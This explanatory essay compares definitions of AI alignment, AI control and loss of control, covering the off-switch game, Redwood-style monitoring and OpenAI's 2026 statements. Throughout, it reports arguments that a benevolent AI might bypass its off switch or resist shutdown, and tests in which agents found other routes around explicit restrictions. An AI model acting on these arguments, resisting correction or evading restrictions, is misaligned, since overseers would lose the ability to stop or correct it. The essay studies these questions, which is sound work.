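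| Target | A thinks H wants apples and buys apples | A knows H wants oranges and buys oranges | A knows about the allergy and buys apples without telling H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to do what H wants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doing what H wants | No | Yes | No |
| Trying to serve H's true goals | No | No | Yes |
| Achieving H's true goals | Yes, by luck | No | Yes |

"Intent alignment" is the usual name for trying to do what the operator wants. Some researchers use "outcome alignment" for doing what the operator wants, and others use it for achieving the operator's true goals. "Value alignment" is closest to trying to serve the true goals, although it often refers to humanity's values rather than one operator's. MIRI's 2014 definition falls somewhere between trying to serve the true goals and achieving them, since a system could hardly pursue beneficial goals "reliably" if it kept failing.

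In the third version, A gets the best result by going behind H's back. This is harmless at a party, but people could not direct a superintelligence that overruled them whenever it thought it understood their goals better. If A had told H about the allergy, H would have asked for apples, and A could have met all four targets by buying them. Christiano has said that by "want" he means some idealised version of what a person wants, so his definition may favour an AI that tells H about the allergy, though that idealised version is hard to define.

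Definitions based on success have a different drawback, which is that they count almost any work that makes AI more capable as alignment work. If A sets out to buy oranges and gets lost, it has not done what H wants, even though its aims were fine. Under these definitions, giving A a better sense of direction would count as alignment. Christiano raised a similar objection to a broad definition from MIRI, under which alignment research is the whole task of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes. Nearly everyone who works on AI believes they are contributing to that task.

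People on MIRI's side reply that people ultimately care about good outcomes. Researchers who study only an AI's intentions might neglect a method that would have worked, such as limiting its abilities. A commenter on *Don't call it AI alignment* defends "AI alignment" as a name for the technical side of getting good outcomes, but concedes that this meaning conflicts with how Russell and Christiano use the term.

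The four targets also consider only the operator and leave out other people, such as the guest with the allergy. In Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a contributor reports asking people in AI what they meant by "value-aligned". They usually said the user's values, whereas Russell had written about the values of the human race. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) says that doing what we really want could mean doing what we intend, what we prefer or what is in our best interest. Hu adds a fourth interpretation, doing what is morally right, because the other three consider only the user.

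LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. LaCroix attributes misalignment to three interacting sources: an AI's objectives, its information, and who its principals are. Better information would prevent the mistake about oranges but would not settle whether A should act for H alone or for the guests as well.

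### Sharing our goals, or cooperating because it pays

Christiano's definition does not say why the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. The AI might share the operator's goals, or it might expect to gain from cooperating. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could do a job well because it can spend its wages on more paperclips, without caring about its employer.

Taken literally, the definition counts this AI as aligned as long as it is trying to do the job. Christiano's postscript suggests otherwise, because it describes alignment as avoiding any difference in preferences. Shapiro and Schachter's agent also had different values from its user, who had to motivate it with incentives. Despite its title, their paper dealt with something closer to an employment contract than to shared values.

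If an AI is safe only because it shares our goals, and it is powerful enough to pursue them without limit, a small error in its goals could be disastrous. An AI that is safe because it benefits from cooperating can have goals quite different from ours, but people have to make sure that it keeps benefiting.

Some people are optimistic about this because an AI that could own property and sell its work would have a lawful way to get what it wants, while trying to seize power would be risky and wasteful. The AI would also have to expect newer AIs to overtake it one day, which would give it a reason to support laws that protect the weak.

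This is a version of Bostrom's incentive methods, so it works only while there is a balance of power. An AI that shared our goals would have no reason to turn on us as it became stronger.

### What it would take to solve the problem for a superintelligence

Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, avoids many of these difficulties by defining the problem in terms of two desired outcomes, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. For Carlsmith, the core of the problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to a loss of control.

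In his terms, an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. A loss of control means that rogue AIs have become the dominant actors on the planet, and humans are sidelined or dead. The AIs need not have worked together, and may still be fighting each other.

This definition leaves out some outcomes that could be just as bad. Carlsmith does not count it as a loss of control if people voluntarily hand over so much power that AIs end up running civilisation. An AI that destroys the world because a doomsday cult built it to do so has not gone rogue under this definition. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country because a dictator wants it to is not rogue either, but it becomes rogue if it refuses to give the army back.

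The Benefits condition requires only that people have access to superintelligent abilities. They must be able to use those abilities to cure cancer, for example, but they need not do it. A totalitarian regime that used the abilities for bad ends would still have access to them. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls "transition benefits", such as help with making the next generation of AI safe and with deciding wisely what to do next.

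People might also get most of the benefits without building superintelligent agents. They could use AI that does not act as an agent, agents that are fast but only somewhat better than humans, or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes four possible outcomes.

- Failing means that a loss of control happens.
- Avoiding the problem means that nobody builds superintelligent agents. This is still the situation in late 2026.
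- Handling the problem means that people build such agents and prevent a loss of control, but cannot safely use their main beneficial abilities. They might be able to trust the agents only with mathematical research, for example.
- Solving the problem means that people build such agents, prevent a loss of control and can safely get the agents to use those abilities as well as if they were trying their hardest to do what people ask.

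Avoiding or handling the problem can still count as a "victory" if people get the main benefits in another way. Carlsmith calls staying safe without those benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

Carlsmith leaves the AI's motives open, which is unusual for a definition of alignment. If developers made a superintelligence safe and useful partly by restricting what it could do, they would have solved the alignment problem as he defines it. Bostrom's "control problem" also includes such restrictions, but Christiano's definition of alignment excludes them, so Carlsmith's "alignment problem" is closer in scope to Bostrom's "control problem" than to Christiano's "alignment problem". In an earlier version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith explains that richer senses of "aligned" too quickly bring to mind an AI that we would trust with unlimited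 power, a standard he does not think we should require.

Carlsmith sets aside several stricter standards for similar reasons. One of them, "safety at all scales", would require people to be able to keep building more powerful AI safely until they had built the most powerful AI possible. He would leave this to the first safe superintelligences, because if they tried their hardest and found no safe way to continue, people today would not have found one either.

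"Fully competitive safety" would require careful developers to keep up with even the most reckless ones. The extra burden of making AI safe, which researchers call the "alignment tax", would have to fall almost to zero. Carlsmith asks only that it be low enough to avoid a loss of control given the actual competition.

Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem requires neither "permanent safety", which would rule out a loss of control forever, nor "near-term safety", which would rule it out for perhaps the first few decades. If one company has a safe and useful superintelligence while a rogue AI from another company is already at large, the first company has solved the problem in his sense, even if humanity loses control a month later. That is an odd thing to call a solution, but the definition separates the technical question of how to make a superintelligence safe from the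 political question of what everyone else is doing.

The most demanding standard is "complete alignment", under which a superintelligence would fully share the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a goal of this kind. The argument for requiring complete alignment is that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals to the extreme, that nobody will be able to correct it, and that even slightly wrong goals would then produce a future with almost nothing of value.

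Carlsmith does not take any of this for granted. People may still be able to limit a superintelligence's options and correct it or shut it down. It might also follow firm rules, such as never lying, whatever its long-term goals are. He finds it hard to believe that human values are so fragile that any small difference would ruin the future. He also acknowledges that people who make the argument generally recommend aiming first for something more modest than complete alignment, such as corrigibility.

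His own standard still depends partly on the AI's goals. He assumes that people will ask the first superintelligences to help design the next ones, so his standard requires at least some of these systems to choose, given their actual options, to help keep their successors safe and open to correction.

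## Can either problem be solved without the other?

If engineers sealed a hostile superintelligence in a computer it couldn't escape, they would control it without having aligned it. A superintelligence that cared about people as much as anyone could want, but wouldn't let them switch it off, would seem to be aligned even though nobody controlled it. If both cases are possible, people could in principle solve either problem without solving the other. However, researchers disagree about how the two terms relate, so not everyone would describe the cases this way.

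### Part, whole, synonym or separate problem

Christiano treats alignment as only one approach to the control problem, since a box that really held would also work.

Other writers treat the two as separate problems. A 2023 forum post, *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, sorts safety methods by whether they act directly on an AI's policy, or how it chooses its actions. It classes monitoring, spending limits and kill switches as control because they leave the policy unchanged, and choosing better rewards or more varied training environments as alignment because this changes the policy. Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection is similar, but he put both under "control".

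In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the law professor Chesterman (2026) connects the two problems to different legal strategies. Chesterman describes the control problem as whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are. Governments could address it by banning systems that replicate themselves or form their own goals, much as treaties ban biological weapons. The alignment problem is whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. Developers could address it by building legal norms such as due process into the AI, a strategy Chesterman calls "educational rather than carceral".

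Chesterman illustrates the control problem with an AI that devastates humanity because someone gave it the wrong objective, making paperclips. A wrong objective is usually given as an example of an alignment failure, but this case is also a control failure because nobody can stop the AI.

AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* says that people sometimes used "AI control" to mean roughly the same as "AI alignment", though the term is now less common. A footnote gives a good reason to treat the problems as one. If we can't control a superintelligence that isn't on our side, then making it safe just means getting it on our side. This reasoning doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people may be able to control without aligning them.

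Carlsmith (2025) reverses Christiano's arrangement by making alignment the whole problem. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes two means of solving it, which are controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options. In his view, the two together might make an AI behave safely even if neither would be enough alone. For example, a cashier who is slightly tempted to steal may leave the money in an unlocked till if there is a camera over it.

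### The four combinations

The forum post combines the two distinctions and illustrates the results with superheroes. Homelander is a murderous superhero from the series *The Boys*.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Under control | Superman helps people and encourages them to implant a kryptonite kill switch in him | People force a kill switch on Homelander |
| Not under control | Superman helps people but doesn't want to answer to them | Homelander does whatever he likes |

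An AI that is both misaligned and uncontrolled is the disaster everyone wants to avoid. If people control a misaligned AI, they should probably switch it off, according to the post, though they might keep one that is only partly misaligned and may accept correction. If an AI is aligned but people don't control it, they might flourish but worry that it will one day make a rare and very harmful mistake.

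Control works differently in the table's two columns, though the table doesn't show this. Superman's switch works because he wants it to, while Homelander's works only if people can overpower him. According to the post, monitors and kill switches would be useless against an AI far more capable than humanity. If so, nobody could keep a misaligned superintelligence under control for long. People could still control an aligned one, but only while it wanted them to.

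The post concludes that we may have to accept aligned AIs over which we have no real control. This doesn't quite follow, because the post's table includes an AI that helps people install a switch. Such an AI could remain under control as long as it kept wanting the switch to work.

### Two hard cases

The different usages give different verdicts on the benevolent AI that refuses shutdown and the hostile AI in a sealed computer.

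| Usage | Benevolent AI that refuses shutdown | Hostile AI in a sealed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is part of control (Christiano) | Aligned if "what the operator wants" means the operator's long-term values, but not if it means the shutdown the operator asks for | Not aligned, but the box deals with the control problem while it holds |
| Separate problems (the forum post and Chesterman) | Aligned but not controlled | Controlled but not aligned |
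| Near-synonyms (AISafety.info) | A success if being "on our side" is enough, with no second word for what is missing | A failure, because the AI is not on our side |
| Alignment is the whole problem (Carlsmith) | Rogue, unless its user or designer intended it to refuse | No loss of control, so people have at best "handled" the problem |

For Carlsmith, an AI that resists shutdown can count as rogue even if its values are excellent, but he does not assume that going rogue is always wrong. If the alternative is a human dictator, the future might be better in the hands of an AI with kinder values. AIs may also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Carlsmith writes that he worries about helping to design unjust forms of control, and that under the abstractions of his own work "you will see cages and chains". He assumes only that it is good to know how to prevent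 rogue behaviour, and leaves open when people should use that knowledge.

A benevolent AI that refuses shutdown also creates a practical problem, because a hostile one would refuse too and give the same reasons. People who saw the refusal would have no good way to tell which AI they had built. A benevolent AI could foresee this, which gives it some reason to accept shutdown even when it is sure that shutdown would be a mistake.

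The disagreement about the sealed AI is mostly over whether a working box counts as a success when people can't safely use most of the AI's abilities.

### Aligned but not corrigible

Christiano has described how a benevolent AI might resist its operator. Suppose someone gives an AI an indirect definition of their long-term values, and it pursues those values effectively. It would probably take power away from that person in the short term, since it could then expand faster and keep them safer. Christiano would call this AI aligned but not corrigible.

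This sounds odd, since few operators want to lose power, but it fits Christiano's idealised sense of "want". Intent alignment in that sense does not guarantee that anyone can stop the AI.

Christiano's intuition is that the reverse does hold, so that a corrigible AI is also aligned. Whether he is right depends on how much "corrigible" includes. An AI that wants to make paperclips but never resists correction or shutdown is corrigible in the basic sense, though hardly aligned. It could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed and shut it down. If a corrigible AI must also help its operator notice and correct mistakes, it is much closer to trying to do what the operator wants.

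Developers can't get corrigibility just by having an AI imitate people, either. Christiano's other example is an AI that imitates a human who is trying to get what they want. Such people don't usually let others switch them off, so an AI imitating them wouldn't either.

### The off-switch game

In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would allow people to shut it down but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an AI that has a positive reason to leave the switch alone. The result became an important part of co-author Russell's case for machines that are uncertain about human values.

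The game has two players, a robot R and a human H. R is considering an action that would be worth *U* to H, where *U* is positive if the action would be good for H and negative if it would be bad. R's only aim is to do what is best for H, but it doesn't know *U*. It can do one of three things.

- R can act at once and bypass H, which is worth *U*.
- R can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- R can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. H then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches R off, which is worth 0.

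Suppose H knows whether the action is good and always chooses correctly. If R defers, H allows the action when *U* is positive and switches R off when *U* is negative. The result is the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0).

R has to choose before it knows *U*, so it compares expected values. An expected value, written E, is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely R thinks each one is. Deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. If R doesn't defer, its best option is to act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected value, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). A short proof shows that deferring is never worse.

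1. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U*. Its average is therefore at least E[*U*].
2. Likewise, max(*U*, 0) is never below 0, so its average is at least 0.
3. Since E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0, it is at least as large as the greater of them.

In symbols, E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0). Deferring is strictly better whenever R thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

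For example, suppose R assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because H will block the action if it is bad. R therefore has an incentive to let H keep the off switch, even though R's estimate is that the action is probably good.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot disabled the person with the switch because it was certain that coffee was all that mattered. R doesn't have that certainty, and it treats H's decision as evidence about what H wants. But if H pressed the switch at random, R would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave the switch working.

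### When the AI trusts itself more than us

Real people make mistakes, so suppose H makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 4, so deferring is better only when *e* is below 0.3.

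That is also R's chance of being wrong if it acts on its own judgement. When a good action would help as much as a bad one would hurt, and R thinks the action is probably good, R does better by deferring only if H is less likely to be wrong than R is. If R were 99 percent sure the action was good, deferring would be better only if H were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

A superintelligence might reasonably trust its own judgement over ours on most subjects. In this game it would then bypass the switch, even though it aims only to serve us and is still somewhat uncertain what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might consider all humans similarly unfit to decide when to switch it off.

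*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient. In the example above, R is equally uncertain whether *e* is 0.1 or 0.4, but it defers only when *e* is 0.1.

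The stakes matter as well as the error rates. Suppose R is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +10, but a bad outcome would be worth −500 instead of −10. R would then defer to a person who was wrong up to about 34 percent of the time. This is encouraging, because an AI that took small chances of catastrophe seriously would defer to quite fallible people.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 percent sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always reliable. But if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better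 by booking without asking, because a hotel she dislikes would lose her only 5 on average, while wrongly cancelling one she likes would lose her 45.

Alice's answer could mislead Rob if Rob misheard her, if she lied, or if she was fooling herself about what she wanted. Better microphones might fix the mishearing, but not the other two problems. Designers also can't sensibly make an AI ignore the possibility that people lie, because understanding human psychology accurately would help it with many of its tasks.

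Neth sees a more serious problem in the fact that Rob's deference depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from writing down human values correctly. If they have to choose the right prior instead, that task may also be very hard. The stakes are also higher outside the hotel example. Neth imagines an AI so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

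The game also resembles a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted an intelligence explosion. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. This may give an AI reason to consult us, but Neth points out that consulting someone is different from deferring to them. If Alice's answers were misleading 2 percent of the time, Rob wouldn't object to hearing her opinion, but it would then book the hotel whatever she said.

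Some AIs might not even want to listen. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An AI might also doubt that it will update correctly, and Neth thinks this doubt would be reasonable, because exact updating can require more computation than any real system can do.

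Designers could try to compensate by making the AI less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is too unsure can't choose useful actions. The loss of usefulness was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from, so this approach may work poorly for complicated work.

### Learning our values without the switch

In the off-switch game, H's decision is R's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If R had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what H wants from them, and then decide whether to act.

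A superintelligence would have many other sources of information about our values, including most of what people have written. Once it had learned all it could from them, it would no longer have a reason to defer to us. It might also anticipate this and resist shutdown now, so that it could act on its improved understanding later. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Defenders of the approach reply that such an AI might be right to resist. If it began by giving some probability to our real values and then learned correctly, it would come to know what is good for us, and shutting it down would leave us worse off. Problems would arise only if its starting assumptions ruled out our real values or if it learned badly.

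This reply is correct, but people want an off switch because they may have got the AI's starting assumptions wrong. An AI that is uncertain about values can accept control while it still has something to learn from us. Once it has nothing left to learn, we are safe only if it has learned the right values.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the AI's task. People should be able to switch the AI off safely, and it should neither block the switch nor cause anyone to use it, but otherwise do its job well. The paper argues that, besides uncertainty, a safe AI needs incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, which place so much value on some things that no amount of something else could outweigh them.

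If an AI valued obeying a stop command in that way, it would not need to think our judgement better than its own. But developers would still have to give it this priority and make sure it lasted. Their aim would be control, but they would be shaping what the AI wants, which most of these writers would call alignment work.

### Is controllability a property of its own?

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and that AI systems also need "controllability". They call a system controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running, and if it stays useful when they don't intervene. Alignment shapes how a system usually behaves, and controllability lets people with authority over the system overrule it when that behaviour isn't good enough.

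In tests, AI agents given risky tasks with explicit restrictions often carried on towards the forbidden result, and adding publicly available safeguards helped only a little. In many cases, an agent acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to get the same result, as if the restriction were only a preference.

One objection is that these failures only show incomplete alignment, because an agent that understood the order and was really trying to do what its operator wanted would stop. Li and colleagues answer that alignment and yielding to a stop signal are different properties, because a model can follow people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to stop when told.

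Their experiments can't settle this, because nobody claims that the agents they tested were fully aligned, and a critic can always say that a better-aligned agent would have stopped. But developers can't yet verify that an AI is fully aligned, and they need a way to stop it in the meantime. That is a good reason to test for controllability separately, even if perfect alignment would make those tests unnecessary.

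Li and colleagues propose a layer of software that checks an agent's actions before they happen and can pause or stop the agent. This could be useful for existing agents, but it would be another form of boxing against a superintelligence, with the same weaknesses.

### Using control to work on alignment

Even if control is only temporary, it could help people solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith distinguishes "safe inputs", situations where an AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully, from "dangerous inputs", where it has such a chance. He describes four steps towards an AI that people can trust in both kinds of situation.

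1. Developers make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and check this accurately.
2. They make sure that it isn't faking, meaning that it isn't behaving well in order to mislead them about what it would do on dangerous inputs.
3. They study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until they can be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous ones.
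4. They give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth step may be fairly straightforward, but that the other three need major scientific progress, which he hopes AI will speed up. The most basic difficulty, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn, is that nobody can safely test whether an AI would turn down a real opportunity to take over.

The first three steps all rely on safe inputs, and an input is safe only if something limits the AI's options, so developers need some control to study alignment. The more capable an AI is, the harder it is to be sure that an input is safe. Developers therefore have a strong reason to learn as much as they can from safe inputs before anyone builds a superintelligence.

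## What do "AI control" and "loss of control" mean today?

Restricting an AI so that people can study it or use it safely has become a research field of its own. Since about 2023, safety researchers have increasingly called it "AI control", meaning work on keeping an AI safe to use even if its goals are bad. Company executives and politicians usually mean something broader when they talk about "control" of AI.

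### AI control in the recent sense

Researchers who work on AI control assume that a model might be working against them, and look for ways of using it that would be safe even then. The *Definitions* chapter of CeSIA's textbook mentions physical or virtual constraints, monitoring and kill switches. A bank may apply the same idea by requiring two people to approve every large payment. Most of its employees are honest, but the rule protects the bank without anyone having to find out which of them are.

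The recent sense of "AI control" covers only part of Bostrom's control problem, roughly what he called capability control, because his problem also includes shaping the AI's goals. The recent sense is also nearly the opposite of Christiano's in 2016, which was close to intent alignment.

This approach is attractive because it changes what developers need to know. To rely on an AI's alignment, they have to know what it wants, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that. Relying on control instead requires them to know what the AI could do if it tried to cause harm, and whether they would stop it in time. This is still difficult, because an AI might hide some of its abilities, but abilities are generally easier to test than motives.

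According to *Definitions*, control deals with the consequences "after the fact" if an AI's preferences diverge from ours. The phrase "after the fact" is a little misleading, since developers have to set up the restrictions before anything goes wrong, without knowing whether the AI's preferences have diverged.

Redwood Research, which developed much of this approach, argues that monitoring may be enough for AIs "in the human regime", meaning those with roughly human abilities, even if superintelligence would require alignment. Monitoring works only if someone can recognise a harmful action. If a superintelligence designed a factory using chemistry that nobody else understood, people could watch every step and still not know whether to approve it. They could ask another AI to check the design, but they would need a reason to trust any AI capable of understanding it too.

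AI may not leave the human regime all at once. Carlsmith thinks even AIs short of superintelligence will probably be far better than people in some important fields. People might be able to check such an AI's business letters but not its work on computer security.

### What do people lose in a "loss of control"?

Some definitions of "loss of control" come close to equating it with the failure of AI control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collect several in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. One, from Somani and colleagues, covers situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Chin and colleagues summarise the definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by Bengio, as AI systems operating outside human control.

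Carlsmith's definition of "loss of control" requires that rogue AIs dominate the planet, which is much more than an AI escaping oversight. He prefers "loss of control" to "AI takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated attempt. He doesn't count voluntary transfers of power, so he contrasts power held by rogue AIs with power held by anyone else, including AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control.

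Chin and colleagues object that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. Most of them mean control of the AI, and assume that people who lost it would also lose the things they care about. But controlling something does not guarantee getting what you want from it.

They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wins the lottery did not control the result, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the sun would rise whatever people did.

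On this account, control has four requirements. Suppose a health ministry wants to shorten hospital waiting times.

- The ministry must be able to set this goal, and to change it later.
- It needs a working "control loop", which means that it can find out how long patients are waiting, decide what to do and then do it.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, such as an epidemic or a strike. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics.
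- The goals of the hospitals must be sufficiently aligned with the ministry's. A hospital that wants only to improve its figures might remove patients from the waiting list without treating them.

Alignment is thus one requirement of control, just as Christiano treated it as one approach to the control problem. But here "control" also applies to hospitals and government departments, and it means people's control over whether they reach their goals.

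AI could undermine any of the four requirements without taking power for itself. In one of the paper's examples, a court is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, and the judges may no longer be able to decide cases reliably, even though no AI has gained power over the court. The AIs that produced the evidence may have done exactly what their users asked. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control.

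By this definition, people could also lack control under a benevolent superintelligence. Suppose it gave everyone food, housing and good health, and would have done so whatever they decided. People would have what they wanted, but they would not be in control of that outcome.

One objection is that nobody ever controlled the economy or public opinion, so nobody can lose control of them. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this from the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it, and should learn to work with its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands a system well enough to steer it reliably towards a goal has imperfect but real control. This is sensible, since otherwise we couldn't distinguish a government that can influence its economy from one that can't.

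A more serious problem is that their definition is too broad. A government that tried and failed to reduce unemployment might have lost control of it in this sense, even with no AI involved. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have existed for a long time, and say that we should always specify who has lost control and at what level. Without those details, the term would cover both a court with too much fake evidence and the end of human civilisation.

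### A government that delegates by choice

A parliament could, without being forced or deceived, pass a law that lets AI systems decide who receives benefits, which taxes to raise and whom the police should investigate. The systems might work well at first.

Ministers might keep the ability to overrule the systems. Or officials might gradually forget how to do the work, until nobody understands the decisions well enough to change them, even though the systems would not resist. In the worst case, ministers try to take back decision-making and the systems block them, though neither the government nor the designers intended this.

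| Definition | Ministers can still overrule the AI | Nobody knows how to take the decisions back | The AI blocks an attempt to take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No loss of control | No loss of control, because the transfer was voluntary | The AI is rogue, but there is a loss of control only if rogue AIs become dominant worldwide |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No loss of control | Probably a loss of control | Loss of control |
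| Chin and colleagues | No loss for the government while it reliably gets the results it wants | Loss of control, because the government can't change its goals | Loss of control |

The definitions differ most clearly on the middle case. The International AI Safety Report's phrase, as Chin and colleagues give it, concerns whether the systems are outside human control, not how they got there, so it probably covers this case. However, someone could argue that an AI that would obey a new instruction is still under control, even if nobody knows what instruction to give.

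Carlsmith leaves the case out because he wants a term for AIs that act against their makers' intentions. But it is not obvious what counts as voluntary. The parliament agreed to use the systems, and may never have agreed to become unable to stop using them. Citizens born after the vote did not agree to either.

Carlsmith does think such transfers matter, because they make rogue behaviour more effective. His cases range from a rogue AI that starts out confined to a secure laboratory and has to seize nearly all its power, to AIs that go rogue after people have already let them run the companies, courts and armed forces. An AI that already runs the police can coerce people much more easily than one that first has to escape from a laboratory. A government between these extremes has not lost control in Carlsmith's sense, but it would be in a poor position if its AI systems went rogue.

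Even when ministers can overrule the AI, other people may have lost control, for example if it wrongly refuses them benefits and nobody will hear their appeal. Chin and colleagues mention a real case in the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. They also say their idea of losing control resembles gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step.

For a government deciding whether to delegate, the most useful question is whether it could reverse the decision later. Chin and colleagues include this in their definition by requiring that people can change their goals. Carlsmith's definition is more useful for judging whether an AI has betrayed the people who built it.

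### How companies and politicians use the words

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

"Intent" here is close to Christiano's intent alignment, since OpenAI wants models to understand people's goals and help achieve them. But the company describes this as part of its work on "value alignment", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revised Spec combines the two ideas, because OpenAI wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations without departing from human intent. It also ranks whose intent takes priority. OpenAI sets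 the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. When a user asks for something outside the limits, the model should follow OpenAI's intent rather than the user's.

OpenAI wants the model itself to be faithful to oversight, which is closer to corrigibility than to AI control in the recent sense. Redwood's approach is for the case where a model has not absorbed the Spec, or only pretends to have. Another OpenAI statement, *built for broad benefit*, lists "aligned with human intent" and "subject to human control" as separate requirements, which suggests that the company does not expect alignment to provide control automatically.

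OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used "control" in different senses in the second half of 2026. In August, he said that people should "deeply control the future", meaning society as a whole and not a handful of companies, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports. In September, he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. This is control of a particular system, as in Russell's definition.

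By early November, Altman was talking about humanity's control over its future. In a post quoted in Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026), he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. Ceding control means giving it up, so Altman was including the voluntary transfers that Carlsmith leaves out. He made this clearer in a New York Times interview on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea".

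Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, developed this view in OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

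The essay distinguishes control from alignment more sharply than the Model Spec does. Altman and Brockman write that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They are concerned about a system that wants what people want but that people can no longer monitor or steer. Such a system would be aligned in Christiano's sense but would leave Russell's control problem unsolved.

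Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, which AI control in the recent sense also requires. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Faisal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this score is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The essay also leaves open where the first threshold should be and who would enforce it.

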